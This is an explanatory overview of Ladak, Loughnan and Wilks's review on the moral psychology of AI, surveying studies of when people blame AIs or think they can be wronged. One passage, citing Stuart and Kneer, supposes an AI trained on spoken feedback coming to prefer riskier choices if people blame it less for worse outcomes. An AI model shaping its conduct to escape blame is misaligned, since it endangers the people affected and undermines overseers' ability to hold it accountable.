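# "The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence" by Ladak, Loughnan and Wilks: when people see AIs as moral agents and moral patients

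## What is the review about, and which ideas does it rest on?

*The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* is a short review article by Ali Ladak, Steve Loughnan and Matti Wilks, psychologists at the University of Edinburgh. It appeared in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, online in 2023 and in print in 2024 (volume 33, pages 27–34). Moral psychology is the study of how people make moral judgments. The review covers when people think an AI has done wrong, when they think someone has wronged an AI, and which features of the person or the AI affect these judgments. This account draws on the review's abstract and on papers that cite it, not on its full text.

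Ladak is also a researcher at the Sentience Institute, a research organisation in New York, and Wilks sits on its advisory board.

In the abstract, Ladak, Loughnan and Wilks observe that people often regard AIs as mere tools even as their cognitive and social abilities grow. They report that several factors affect moral judgments about AIs. Some also affect how people judge one another, such as mind perception, which means judging what mental capacities another being has, whether or not it has them. Others seem specific to AIs, such as how strongly a person identifies as a science-fiction fan. For future research, they highlight the latest chatbots and the more advanced AIs likely to follow.

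### Moral agents, moral patients and attributions

Suppose a self-driving car runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg. A bystander who thinks the car did wrong is treating it as a moral agent, a being that can do right or wrong. Suppose a man kicks a robot dog. A bystander who thinks the man wronged the dog, and didn't just damage its owner's property, is treating the dog as a moral patient, a being that others can treat rightly or wrongly. A being can be one without being the other. Most people would say that a newborn baby can be wronged but can't do wrong.

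The proviso about the owner matters because it is hard to measure people's judgments about an AI separately from their judgments about its owner or developer. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked people how wrong it would be to harm various AIs and how far each AI would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. They concede that such questions cannot fully separate the two kinds of judgment, though a supplementary analysis led them to think this did not explain their results.

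The review is about attributions, which are people's judgments that a being has some capacity or standing. These judgments can be wrong, since people may see pain in a machine that feels none or miss it in one that does. What AIs are, and what anyone owes them, is a separate debate, mostly among philosophers. *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* (Lima, Zhunis and colleagues, 2021) outlines the range of positions. Some philosophers hold that robots could never have rights because people make them for a purpose, others would grant them moral status if they became conscious, and others tie moral status to the relationships people form with a machine. Surveys can't settle this debate because they measure only what people believe about AIs, so even if nine in ten people said that chatbots feel nothing, that wouldn't show whether chatbots feel anything.

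The moral circle is the set of beings that a person thinks deserve moral consideration, which is concern for a being for its own sake. Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences*, analysed eight existing measures of moral consideration and found three distinct components, which they called mind perception, psychological expansion and practical consideration. Two surveys on the moral consideration of AIs can therefore have different results because they measured different things.

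### Mind perception theory

Most research on why people blame a car or pity a robot dog builds on the idea that they first form an impression of what kind of mind the thing has, then base their moral judgment on that impression. The theory grew out of *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, a one-page paper by Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007).

Their online survey had thirteen characters. Seven were living humans: a fetus, an infant, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and a robot named Kismet. Each respondent picked one of eighteen mental capacities, such as the capacity to feel pain, and compared the characters two at a time, marking on a five-point scale which had more of it. There were 78 possible pairs. The researchers collected 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040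 people. Some surveys asked for one of six personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more, instead of a mental capacity.

Next they averaged the ratings and looked for capacities that rose and fell together across the characters. If the characters that rank high on hunger also rank high on fear, a single factor can represent both. The researchers used a statistical technique called principal components analysis to reduce all eighteen capacities at once, and found two factors. They named the first experience, and it included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage and six other capacities. They named the second agency, and it included self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. In this literature, perceived experience is how far people think a being can feel, and perceived agency is how far they think it can plan, act and control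 itself.

God scored high on agency and low on experience, and the robot, Kismet, showed the same pattern less strongly. Ladak and colleagues read the 2007 results as placing Kismet's agency between that of the chimpanzee and that of the five-year-old girl, and its experience at about the level of a dead person's. An agency score above a chimpanzee's is surprising for a machine that communicated in babbles, but the description given to respondents probably raised it. Gray and colleagues reproduce that description in their *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007). Respondents read that Kismet was a "sociable" robot that picks up social signals from sound and sight and sends its own back. This comes close to attributing two of the seven agency capacities, communication and emotion recognition, to Kismet before respondents had rated anything.

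Gray and colleagues used the personal judgments to link agency and experience to morality. One question asked which of two characters would more deserve punishment if both had caused a person's death. Across the thirteen characters, the answers correlated strongly with agency (r = 0.82) and weakly with experience (r = 0.22). Another asked which character it would be more painful for the respondent to harm, and those answers correlated strongly with experience (r = 0.85) and weakly with agency (r = 0.26). Gray and colleagues concluded that agency is linked to moral agency and hence to responsibility, and experience to moral patiency and hence to rights. In 2012 Kurt Gray and several co-authors, including Wegner, developed this into a general theory that whether people see something as a moral agent depends mainly on the agency they perceive in it, and whether they see it as a moral patient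 depends mainly on the experience they perceive in it.

The 2007 findings support that theory less strongly than their fame suggests. They are correlations over thirteen data points, so they cannot show that one judgment causes the other. "Morality", defined for respondents as telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing, was one of the seven capacities in the agency factor, so agency was likely to correlate with deserved punishment. Respondents also rated how painful it would be for them to harm something, which measures their reluctance rather than whether they think the thing would be wronged.

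A later test on AIs supported about half of the theory. Ladak and colleagues had 975 people in the United States rate a selection from 14 AIs and 12 other entities on scales from 0 to 100. Among the AIs, each extra point of perceived experience went with 0.43 points more moral patiency, against 0.20 for each point of perceived agency, roughly as the theory predicts. For moral agency, the figures were nearly equal, at 0.28 for perceived agency and 0.26 for perceived experience. People who saw more feeling in an AI also held it more responsible, which the theory does not obviously explain. Together, perceived agency and experience explained only 11% of the variance in moral agency and 18% in moral patiency.

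### One dimension, two, three or five?

Mind perception theory needs at least two dimensions, because with only one it could not link blame and sympathy to different perceived qualities of a mind. Several groups have disputed how many dimensions there are.

Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, argue that people perceive minds along a single dimension, from no mind to a fully developed one. In four studies, undergraduates rated at least 40 entities, including rocks, hurricanes, whales, universities and Siri. Every student rated every entity on every capacity, and the researchers used nine statistical methods to estimate how many dimensions the ratings contained. All nine methods supported one dimension in two of the studies, and eight did in the other two. The 2007 data are fairly close to this result, because the first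 factor accounted for 88% of the variance and the second for only 8%.

If this is right, whatever makes an AI seem more mindful should raise both the blame it attracts and the protection people want for it. But there are reasons to doubt that one dimension is enough. The students rated only eleven capacities across all four studies, as Tzelios and colleagues acknowledge, and further dimensions are hard to detect with so short a list. The entities also ranged from a chair to an adult human, which tends to produce one dominant dimension because the chair is at the bottom of every scale and the adult is near the top. Some entities in between need a second dimension. Ladak and colleagues found that people rate a corporation high on agency and low on experience, and AIs show a weaker version of the same profile, which a single dimension can't describe.

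The best-known three-dimensional model comes from *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (2017). Weisman, Dweck and Markman wanted to know which mental capacities people think go together. In the 2007 survey, each person had compared beings on a single capacity. In the 2017 studies, each person rated a single being, such as a beetle or a robot, on 40 capacities, except in one study where people rated the two side by side. Three clusters emerged in all four studies: body (hunger, pain and fatigue), heart (pride, guilt, embarrassment and telling right from wrong) and mind (seeing, remembering and working toward a goal). When the same researchers repeated the 2007 procedure, they found the original two factors, experience and agency. They concluded, and it seems right, that those two factors describe how people distinguish between beings, while the three clusters describe how people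 group mental capacities.

The difference matters for AIs because people in these studies readily agreed that a robot can see things and sense temperatures, which look like forms of experience, but denied it free will and a sense of right and wrong, which look like forms of agency. Summarizing these answers as "middling agency, low experience" hides that pattern. Weisman and colleagues also suspect that ordinary moral judgment doesn't separate agency from experience as the two-dimensional theory does, for example when people ask whether a wrongdoer feels remorse or whether a victim provoked the attack.

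Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, argued that the agency factor combines planning and self-control with memory and emotion recognition, which are not obviously agentic, and that several capacities assigned to experience fit agency almost as well. Consciousness, for instance, loaded 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency. With longer lists of capacities, he found three dimensions: affect, moral and mental regulation, and reality interaction (perceiving, learning, communicating and acting). The old agency factor splits between the second and the third. That would matter for blame, because a person might think a chatbot is excellent at remembering and communicating but see no moral understanding in it, and a scale that combines the two could not measure the difference.

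Malle found five dimensions only when he asked people which capacities they would *want* a robot to have, though writers on AI sometimes cite him for a five-dimensional model. In that condition, affect split into negative and positive feelings, and moral thinking separated from understanding other minds. Even then, his preferred statistical test indicated three dimensions, and he chose five because the three made no sense as groupings.

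The number of factors may also vary by culture. *The Minds of God(s) and Humans* (Willard and McNamara, 2019) found agency and experience in American and Canadian samples but three factors in Fiji, where capacities related to social relationships formed a separate group. At least among Americans, studies keep finding a rough division between bodily feeling on one side and thought and control on the other. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life* (2025) reports it again in adults' ideas about infants and children, and notes the resemblance to the earlier models. That division may be enough to predict whether people will blame an AI or feel for it. Ladak and colleagues adopted it in 2025 because others had replicated it with robots.

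### The other review with the same title

The review by Ladak, Loughnan and Wilks is easy to confuse with a longer article by Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024), also called *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. The longer article appeared in the *Annual Review of Psychology* (volume 75, pages 653 to 675) and went online in September 2023.

The two reviews use "agent" and "patient" differently. Ladak, Loughnan and Wilks ask when people see an AI as one or the other. Bonnefon and colleagues use the terms to sort experiments, counting a machine as an agent when its actions affect people and as a patient when people's actions affect it. They explicitly take no position on what machines are, and they say laypeople may use the words differently. Their section on agents therefore covers topics well beyond whether people see machines as agents, such as how many crashes people will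 tolerate from self-driving cars and whose values should decide who gets a kidney. The section on patients is largely about economic games, in which people cooperate with machines, but less than they do with other humans.

Bonnefon and colleagues also add a third role, the moral proxy, for machines that stand between one person and another. The proxy can be a delegate, as when a seller lets an algorithm set prices and colludes with competitors without intending to. Someone who does intend harm can specify the result they want and avoid looking at how the machine achieves it. The proxy can also be a disguise, when people use AI to change how they write, look or sound. Software can already remove the foreign accent from a call-centre worker's voice. This may spare the worker racist abuse, but Bonnefon and colleagues point out that it also accommodates the racism. In such cases the moral question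 is between two humans, and it can arise even if nobody involved believes the machine has a mind.

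## When do people hold an AI responsible for doing wrong?

Ordinary people are more willing to blame a robot than many philosophers, who think it makes no sense to blame something that cannot bear ill will or feel sorry for what it did. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, cite experiments by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which roughly 60 to 70% of participants were comfortable blaming artificial agents for violating moral norms. If mind perception theory is right, this blame should depend mainly on how much agency people see in the machine. The best-known experiments appeared between 2014 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so participants judged fictional robots and single-purpose software, not AIs they had talked to.

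### Three early experiments

Andrew Monroe, Kyle Dillon and Bertram Malle wanted to know whether people blame an agent because they think it has a soul or because they think it can choose. In the first of their two experiments, described by Malle's university (Brown University, 2014), 197 online volunteers each read about one of five agents: a normal human, an "akratic" human who could not use his thoughts to control his actions, a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body, an AI in a human body, or an advanced robot. Volunteers rated how much blame the agent deserved for each of seven transgressions of varying seriousness, then answered questions about its capacities.

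The normal human and the cyborg received the most blame, and the akratic human and the robot received the least. Ladak and colleagues note, though, that even the robot's score was close to the middle of the scale. The best predictors of blame were the perceived ability to choose intentionally and freedom from other people's control. A second experiment, with 124 volunteers, used four agents, one for each combination of having or lacking a soul and having or lacking choice. Having a soul made no difference to blame, although 68% of the volunteers believed in souls.

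The comparison between the two humans comes closest to showing a cause, because they differed mainly in self-control and the one without it received less blame. The evidence about machines is weaker. Unlike the cyborg, the robot had no human brain, which people associate with many things besides choice, so they may have blamed the robot less for another reason. Volunteers also rated the agent's capacities after blaming it, and some may have adjusted those ratings to match the blame they had given.

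Shank and DeSanti (2018), in *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations*, used seven events reported in the media. One involved an AI beauty contest judge that chose mostly light-skinned winners, and another involved racist parole decisions. The researchers varied whether participants read a version in which the violation occurred and whether they received information about the AI's algorithm. Including either the violation or the information made participants more likely to report a moral violation. Only 43.5% of those who read about a violation were sure that one had occurred.

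Participants attributed more wrongness to the AI when there was a violation, and they gave it moderate ratings for awareness, intentionality and responsibility. The researchers controlled which version people read, so they could show that the violation caused the rise in wrongness. People who saw more mind in the AI also attributed more wrongness and intention to it, but this was a correlation, so perceived mind may not have caused those judgments. The information about the algorithm raised perceived mind only marginally.

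Stuart and Kneer's own experiment had a tighter design. In their story, Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with AI that "can make its own decisions", and either knew about the pollution or didn't. Then either the season was dry and many people suffered serious health problems, or heavy rain diluted the fertilizer and no one was harmed. Each of 513 participants in the United States read one of the twelve versions and rated wrongness and blame from 1 to 7.

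Knowledge of the risk affected blame most, explaining about 22% of the variance that the other factors left over, compared with about 4% for the kind of agent. Participants judged the act about equally wrong whoever did it. They blamed the company about as much as the human, and the robot somewhat less. These results are good causal evidence that people blame a robot more if they believe it knew the risk.

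Stuart and Kneer also tested whether people mean it literally when they say a robot "knew" something. They offered more cautious wordings, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution, and participants did not favor these more for the robot than for the human. Stuart and Kneer concluded that people attribute real knowledge to robots. In half the versions, however, the story had already stated that Jarvis knew, so participants who agreed may only have been repeating the story.

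Stuart and Kneer's strangest finding was that the robot received less blame when people fell ill than when nobody did. They suggest that once there are victims, people look for a human who can answer for the harm. They didn't test this, since they asked only about the robot, Jarvis, and not about the farming company that used it. The effect also needs replication, because only about 45 people read each robot version, and the difference was barely significant when the robot knew the risk (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078).

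### Autonomy, human likeness and severity of harm

Autonomy seems to increase blame. Ladak and colleagues cite a study in which people held crime-prediction systems more responsible when the systems were more autonomous. Stuart and Kneer cite another in which people blamed a robot more when it seemed to fail for lack of effort rather than lack of ability. A robot that didn't try could have done otherwise, which is roughly what Monroe's volunteers cared about. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) later argued that the particular agent's capacity to choose affects such judgments, while a general belief in free will has little or no effect.

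Human likeness has a less consistent effect. Ladak and colleagues cite evidence that people are more willing to punish human-like robots because they see more language and thought in them. But when Malle and colleagues used a trolley problem, in which an agent can sacrifice one person to save several, people blamed a humanoid robot about as much as a human for failing to make the sacrifice, and blamed a mechanical-looking robot and a disembodied AI more. Perhaps people expect an obvious machine to save the greater number, and more readily forgive hesitation in something that looks like a person.

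Studies conflict on how the severity of harm affects blame. People blamed Stuart and Kneer's robot less after serious harm, but Stuart and Kneer describe another experiment in which people blamed AI drivers more than human drivers for the same accidents, and the gap widened as the harm grew. Bonnefon and colleagues report in their longer review that, in many experiments, people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for comparable crashes. But when a human and a semi-autonomous car both fail to avoid a pedestrian, people typically blame the human most. People also react less strongly to discrimination by a machine than by a human, perhaps because they don't suspect the machine of intending to discriminate. Whether people blame a machine more than a human therefore depends on the setting, and probably on whether a human could have prevented the harm.

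### Blaming a machine without wanting it to decide

People who are willing to blame a machine for a decision may still object to its making the decision at all. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), ran nine studies with online participants, mostly from the United States and Canada. In several of them, participants read that either a human or a computer would make a life-altering decision, and rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable this was. The averages were:

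| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

The last row shows that participants preferred the doctor even when the computer made the same choice and the child recovered. Expecting bad results therefore can't be the only reason people object to machines.

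Bigman and Gray argue that much of the aversion arises because people perceive less mind in a computer than in a human. In the study where the child died, participants gave the computer 2.31 out of 5 for agency and 1.12 for experience, against 4.10 and 3.96 for the doctor. When the analysis adjusted for these ratings, the difference in acceptability disappeared. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because someone who dislikes the idea of a computer deciding may also rate its mind lower.

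The direct test gave the explanation little support. In one study, the computer spoke in an expressive voice and described itself as having emotions. This raised its experience rating from 1.14 to 1.95, but acceptability did not change significantly (2.29 to 2.43). Bigman and Gray suspect that a machine that seemed to have feelings also unnerved people, which would have cancelled out any gain in acceptability.

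A visible advantage in skill had a much larger effect. When the doctor and the computer each had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer, but 72% did when the computer's rate was 95%. The comparison had to be explicit. Participants who rated only one of the two did not find a highly successful computer significantly more acceptable than an average one. Most participants also accepted a computer as an adviser. Of 100, 64 wanted the doctor to decide with the computer's advice, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and 4 wanted the computer to decide.

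People can consistently blame a machine for a decision and still not want it to make such decisions. To blame Jarvis, a participant only has to accept that Jarvis knew the fertilizer was dangerous and could have chosen not to use it. Letting a computer decide on a child's surgery takes more than that, including trust in its future choices and perhaps a belief that it grasps what the child's death would mean. Parents make the same distinction when they blame a fourteen-year-old for crashing a car they would never have let him drive. Seeing moderate agency in a machine may be enough for people to blame it, while seeing very little capacity for experience counts against letting it decide. This is an inference from separate experiments, since Bigman and Gray did not study blame, and Stuart and Kneer did not ask whether a robot should have been managing the fields.

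### Does a more intelligent AI seem more moral?

AIs have become far more capable since these experiments, which could change what people expect of them morally. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, by Myers and Everett, reports nine preregistered studies (the researchers recorded their plans in advance) with 3,895 participants. In the five main studies, British participants read about an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Some read that experts had rated the agent's intelligence as extremely high or very low. Others read that a breakthrough had suddenly raised it from very low to superhuman.

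Participants expected the more intelligent agent to be more moral, whether it was Tom or OmegaAI. This could have been reasonable if they only meant that a smarter agent knows more about moral rules, so Myers and Everett separated moral competence, such as understanding norms and predicting harm, from moral motivation, such as wanting to help people and treat them fairly. They also told participants that intelligence meant only the ability to achieve whatever goals the agent had. Ratings of competence rose more, but ratings of motivation rose too. In one study with 362 people, the sudden increase in intelligence had a large effect on the AI's perceived moral motivation (d = 1.07) and about half that effect on Tom's (d = 0.56).

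Myers and Everett consider the inference about motivation risky. They draw on the orthogonality thesis, an argument from AI safety that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal. More capable models currently tend to match human moral judgments better, but Myers and Everett attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, which a developer could skip. In their last study, participants expected greater intelligence to make an AI both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

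The researchers set the level of intelligence, so its effect on perceived morality is causal. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because the descriptions gave participants little other information and some included an explicit instruction to consider the agent's intelligence when answering. Expecting an AI to behave well is also different from holding it responsible when it doesn't. People might blame an AI more harshly for a failure if they had thought it moral, or they might give it the benefit of the doubt, but Myers and Everett did not measure blame.

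In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 758 people, mostly Malaysian students, two-thirds of them aged 18 to 20. Respondents imagined asking a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude about personal dilemmas, like a conflict between religious belief and a personal choice, and then rated chatbots on several qualities.

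Participants who saw more agency in chatbots also saw more morality in them, meaning a capacity to tell right from wrong (standardised coefficient 0.28). Perceived intelligence and likeability were also linked to perceived morality (0.20 and 0.21), but not significantly to agency. Seeming alive and seeming human-like were linked to agency but had no significant direct link to morality. If this holds up, people can credit an intelligent, likeable chatbot with a moral sense without thinking that it acts on its own. Such a chatbot would be a poor candidate for blame by the standard of Monroe's volunteers.

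Liew and colleagues report that agency "mediates" the effect of human likeness on morality, but they rely on correlations between answers to a single questionnaire, which can't show which of these perceptions comes first. Respondents who already trusted a chatbot's moral advice may have come to see it as more independent. The survey also gave respondents no advice to judge. The measures of seeming alive and seeming human-like overlapped so much (0.89, just under the accepted limit of 0.90) that their separate effects are uncertain.

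### Blame for the machine or for its makers?

Shank and DeSanti's experiment is the best evidence that people who blame a robot are at least partly blaming the machine itself, and not just whoever built it or put it to work. After a violation, participants attributed more wrongness to the AI but not to the organization, the programmer or the users, whom they could rate separately. This isn't conclusive, because it concerns only the increase in wrongness. Participants may have faulted the people behind the AI for using such a system at all, whether or not it committed a violation.

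The same result is troubling if the makers are at fault. Ladak and colleagues found that people held a self-driving Tesla about as responsible for harm as a chimpanzee, and they warn that blaming an AI may deflect responsibility from its developers. Some evidence for this comes from research by Minjoo Joo of Sookmyung Women's University in Seoul, described in a press release on Scimex, *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds if they seem human*. Participants gave more blame to AIs whose minds they perceived as more human-like, and when Joo asked them to distribute blame, they tended to give less to the company. If they had to divide a fixed total, giving more to the AI would leave less for everyone else, so the result may overstate how far people would excuse the company if they judged it separately.

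Philosophers worry about a related problem called the responsibility gap. If an AI makes its own decisions, its owner and programmer may not have intended, foreseen or been able to prevent the harm it causes, so blaming them may be unfair. Blaming the AI may also be unjustified. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), argue that even a robot with every capacity a moral agent needs would lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, because of its history. That would leave nobody to blame. One reply, which Stuart and Kneer credit to the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, is that people who use an AI knowing the risk are responsible for what it does. This closes the gap for known risks but not for harms that no one could have foreseen.

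Stuart and Kneer offer a more hopeful reply from psychology. If people blame a robot less once it has caused harm, the humans behind it will find it harder to shift blame onto it in the cases that matter most. They also warn that an AI that learns from people's spoken feedback could come to prefer riskier choices if people blamed it less for worse outcomes. The research on shared crashes somewhat supports the idea that people look for a human to blame. But they blame the driver, who may have had little control over the car, rather than the company that designed it.

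## When do people think an AI can be wronged?

People find it easier to blame an AI than to believe that it can be wronged. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research finding that people attribute more moral agency than moral patiency to systems such as ChatGPT, and routinely leave AIs out of the moral circle. According to *HEXACO personality dimensions as predictors of environmental attitudes*, Rottman and colleagues found that people usually expand their inner circle to unfamiliar groups of humans first, then to animals and the natural world, though some put nature ahead of other people. AIs have no obvious place in that order because they are neither human nor alive.

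Participants gave AIs little moral consideration in the survey Pauketat and Anthis conducted for *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences*, which predates ChatGPT. The survey asked whether the feelings of existing AIs are worth the same as human feelings, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (definitely). The average answer was 1.92, compared with 3.15 for future AIs. Another seven-point scale measured how far participants would exclude AIs from considerations such as fairness, and the average was 5.00.

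### Which rights would people give a robot?

In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked 1,270 online participants in the United States about 11 rights that future AIs and robots might have, such as rights to sue, own assets, speak freely and receive pay. They scored the answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Only protection from cruel treatment had a positive average. The other ten rights had negative averages, and participants rejected the right to life and the right to own assets most strongly. A smaller but more representative sample of 164 people ranked the rights similarly.

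Participants then spent about a minute and a half reading cards about legal rights and answered again. The most effective cards gave examples of non-human things that already have rights, such as corporations and New Zealand's Whanganui River. These raised support by 0.41 points on average, but no right in the study moved from average disagreement to average agreement. The change may have little to do with moral patiency. A corporation can sue without anyone thinking that it suffers, so a participant could accept the same arrangement for an AI on practical grounds.

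In *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks (2022) asked 439 people about 20 rights for robots. People were more willing to grant robots access to energy and updates than the right to vote or own property. Here too, the reasons may be partly practical, since anyone who owns a robot wants it charged and updated anyway. But people's willingness also depended on the thoughts and feelings they believed robots had or would have, which suggests that they weren't thinking only about maintenance.

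### Who cares about AIs?

Pauketat and Anthis studied what distinguishes people who extend moral consideration to AIs from people who don't. They recruited 300 Americans online and analysed the answers of the 283 who passed an attention check. These participants were fairly young (34 on average) and leaned liberal. They answered questions about their personality, their beliefs and their emotions toward AIs, then completed measures of moral consideration, including judgments about AIs' minds, support for AI rights and a chance to donate part of a $2 bonus.

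The strongest predictors were substratism, techno-animism, identifying as a science-fiction fan, and feeling positive emotions toward AIs, such as respect and compassion. Substratism is prejudice against AIs because they are not made of biological material. Techno-animism is the belief that technological objects can have a soul, a life force or some degree of personhood.

Substratism predicted greater exclusion of AIs from considerations such as fairness (standardised coefficient 0.48), while techno-animism (−0.38), science-fiction fandom (−0.36) and positive emotions (−0.29) predicted less. For example, people one standard deviation higher in fandom tended to score 0.36 standard deviations lower in exclusion, after adjusting for the predictors already in the analysis. The full set of predictors explained 70% of the variance, which is unusually high for a survey of attitudes.

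Some of that success is probably circular, because one statement in the substratism scale was that artificial beings always count morally for less than humans, and a person who agrees with it has nearly answered the question about exclusion. The predictors explained only 19% of the variance in donations. The best predictor was a diet that restricts animal products, which is unsurprising because the charities that received the most were Mercy For Animals and the World Wildlife Fund.

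A preference for social hierarchy is associated with racism and with putting humans above animals, but it mattered less for prejudice against AIs than Pauketat and Anthis had expected. Prejudice against AIs therefore does not seem to be simply an extension of prejudice against humans and animals.

Science-fiction fandom has no real counterpart in judgments about humans, probably because people don't need stories to learn that humans can suffer. They know it from being human and living among others. Novels can change how readers see an unfamiliar group of people, but those readers already know that members of the group feel pain. The whole idea that an AI could suffer may come from fiction. Participants reported contact with AIs, or with media about them, only a few times a year on average, so for many of them the most vivid example of a machine with feelings probably came from a film or a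 novel.

We don't know whether the stories cause the concern, because people who already sympathise with robots may enjoy science fiction more. The coefficient for fandom also isn't adjusted for substratism or techno-animism, which Pauketat and Anthis added to the analysis later. They wondered whether fandom would still matter once real AIs became more sophisticated. That has now largely happened, but a survey from 2021 can't show whether fandom still matters.

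### Which AIs do people care about?

A conjoint experiment can show which features of an AI make people think it would be worse to harm. People repeatedly choose which of two AIs it would be worse to harm, and each AI's features are set at random. If someone picks an AI that expresses emotions and has a human-like body over one that does neither, that single choice doesn't show which feature made the difference. Over many choices, though, AIs that express emotions have, on average, the same mix of bodies as AIs that don't, so if people pick them more often, the emotions must be the reason. If people pick 60% of the AIs that express emotions and 40% of those that don't, the effect is 20 percentage points.

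Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, used this method with 1,163 participants in the United States. Each participant chose between two "artificial beings" 13 times, picking the one it would be more morally wrong to harm. The experiment covered 11 features, and each participant saw seven of them. Unless the table notes otherwise, each effect compares beings that have a feature "to a great extent" with beings that don't have it at all.

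| Feature | Effect on being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognizes emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Human-like body, rather than no body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Behaves autonomously | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |
| Intelligent to a great extent, rather than somewhat | 8.4 |
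| Social companion, rather than another purpose | 8.2 to 11.5 |

Every feature made harming the AI seem worse. The large effect of expressing emotions makes sense if perceived experience is the basis of moral patiency. The effect of moral judgment is harder to explain, because morality belonged to the agency factor in the 2007 survey by Gray, Gray and Wegner. Trying to avoid damage, perhaps the listed feature closest to a sign of pain, had only about half the effect of acting morally.

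Ladak and colleagues point out that four of the top five features would help an AI treat humans well. They suggest that people see AIs as a threat and so reserve the most concern for those that show good intentions. This explanation is plausible for cooperation and moral judgment, but less convincing for expressing emotions, since an AI could also express anger. The experiment also did not measure whether participants felt threatened.

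The effects are also relative, because participants had to pick one AI from each pair. A person who thought that harming either would be trivial still contributed 13 choices. "Harm" could also mean different things for different AIs, since a person can kick a robot but can only delete a program. Ladak and colleagues checked this by asking 20 new people to explain their choices. Most gave reasons about the AIs themselves rather than particular ways of harming them, and they understood harm broadly, including psychological harm.

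### Autonomy and sentience

AIs in films often both act independently and have feelings, so it is hard to know which quality people respond to. Pauketat and colleagues separated the two in four experiments with 2,702 participants in the United States, who read about an AI assistant called Corion. In the autonomous version, Corion turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, then decided to read about wind instead of doing calculations. In the sentient version, Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze. In matching versions, Corion lacked these capacities. All participants then read that Corion was blamed for a mistake at work and had to work overtime after its colleagues had stopped. The questions about moral consideration and threat were about AIs in general, such as whether they deserve respect or may harm future generations.

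The first experiment varied only autonomy, which raised support for treating AIs well by 0.44 standard deviations. The second varied only sentience, which had a smaller effect on the same measure, 0.24 standard deviations, just short of significance (p = 0.054). The third and fourth varied both. In the fourth, which had 1,451 participants, each quality clearly raised moral consideration, and sentience had a slightly larger effect. AIs with both qualities received little more consideration than AIs with only one.

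Pauketat and colleagues combined the four experiments and concluded that sentience has larger effects than autonomy (0.90 standard deviations against 0.70). Those averages include outcomes that follow much more directly from the descriptions than moral consideration does, such as how much of a mind Corion seemed to have. For moral consideration alone, the evidence that sentience matters more is weak. Sentience had larger effects in the third and fourth experiments, but autonomy had larger effects when each was varied separately.

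Autonomy may increase support for treating AIs well partly by making people suspect that AIs have feelings. In the first experiment, where the description dealt only with autonomy, participants rated the autonomous Corion about 30 points higher out of 100 on sentience. But autonomy also increased support when participants read that Corion had no moods or emotions, so suspected feelings are probably not the whole explanation. Lima and colleagues also found that people were slightly more open to rights for AIs when the survey described the AIs as fully autonomous.

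Autonomy also made AIs seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it, though the effect was small, while sentience did so in only one of three. Reading about an autonomous AI therefore left people both more concerned for AIs and more worried about them. This fits poorly with the idea that people withhold concern from AIs because they feel threatened. Pauketat and Anthis's finding that worries about robots, such as losing jobs to them, did little to predict moral consideration also fits poorly with that idea.

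### Does it matter if ChatGPT says no?

People who think someone can be wronged usually think that person's refusal matters. Brake, Lee and Friedman (2026) tested this in *Not All Authors Are Equal*, which reports five experiments about plagiarism with 1,705 participants in the United States. Participants read about Emma, who enters a poetry contest with a poem she didn't write. The poem came from a friend, a little-known blog or ChatGPT. In the fourth experiment, the source either told Emma to use the poem however she liked or asked her not to share it. Participants rated how immoral it was to use the poem on a scale from 1 to 7.

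A friend's refusal raised the average rating from 4.04 to 5.88, and a refusal from the blog raised it from 4.39 to 6.02. The rating was 4.53 when ChatGPT gave permission and 4.91 when it refused, which was not a significant difference. The fifth experiment replaced the contest with a private foundation that gave a small prize to every good poem and announced no winners, so Emma was not beating honest competitors or fooling readers. Refusal again mattered for the friend and the blog but not for ChatGPT.

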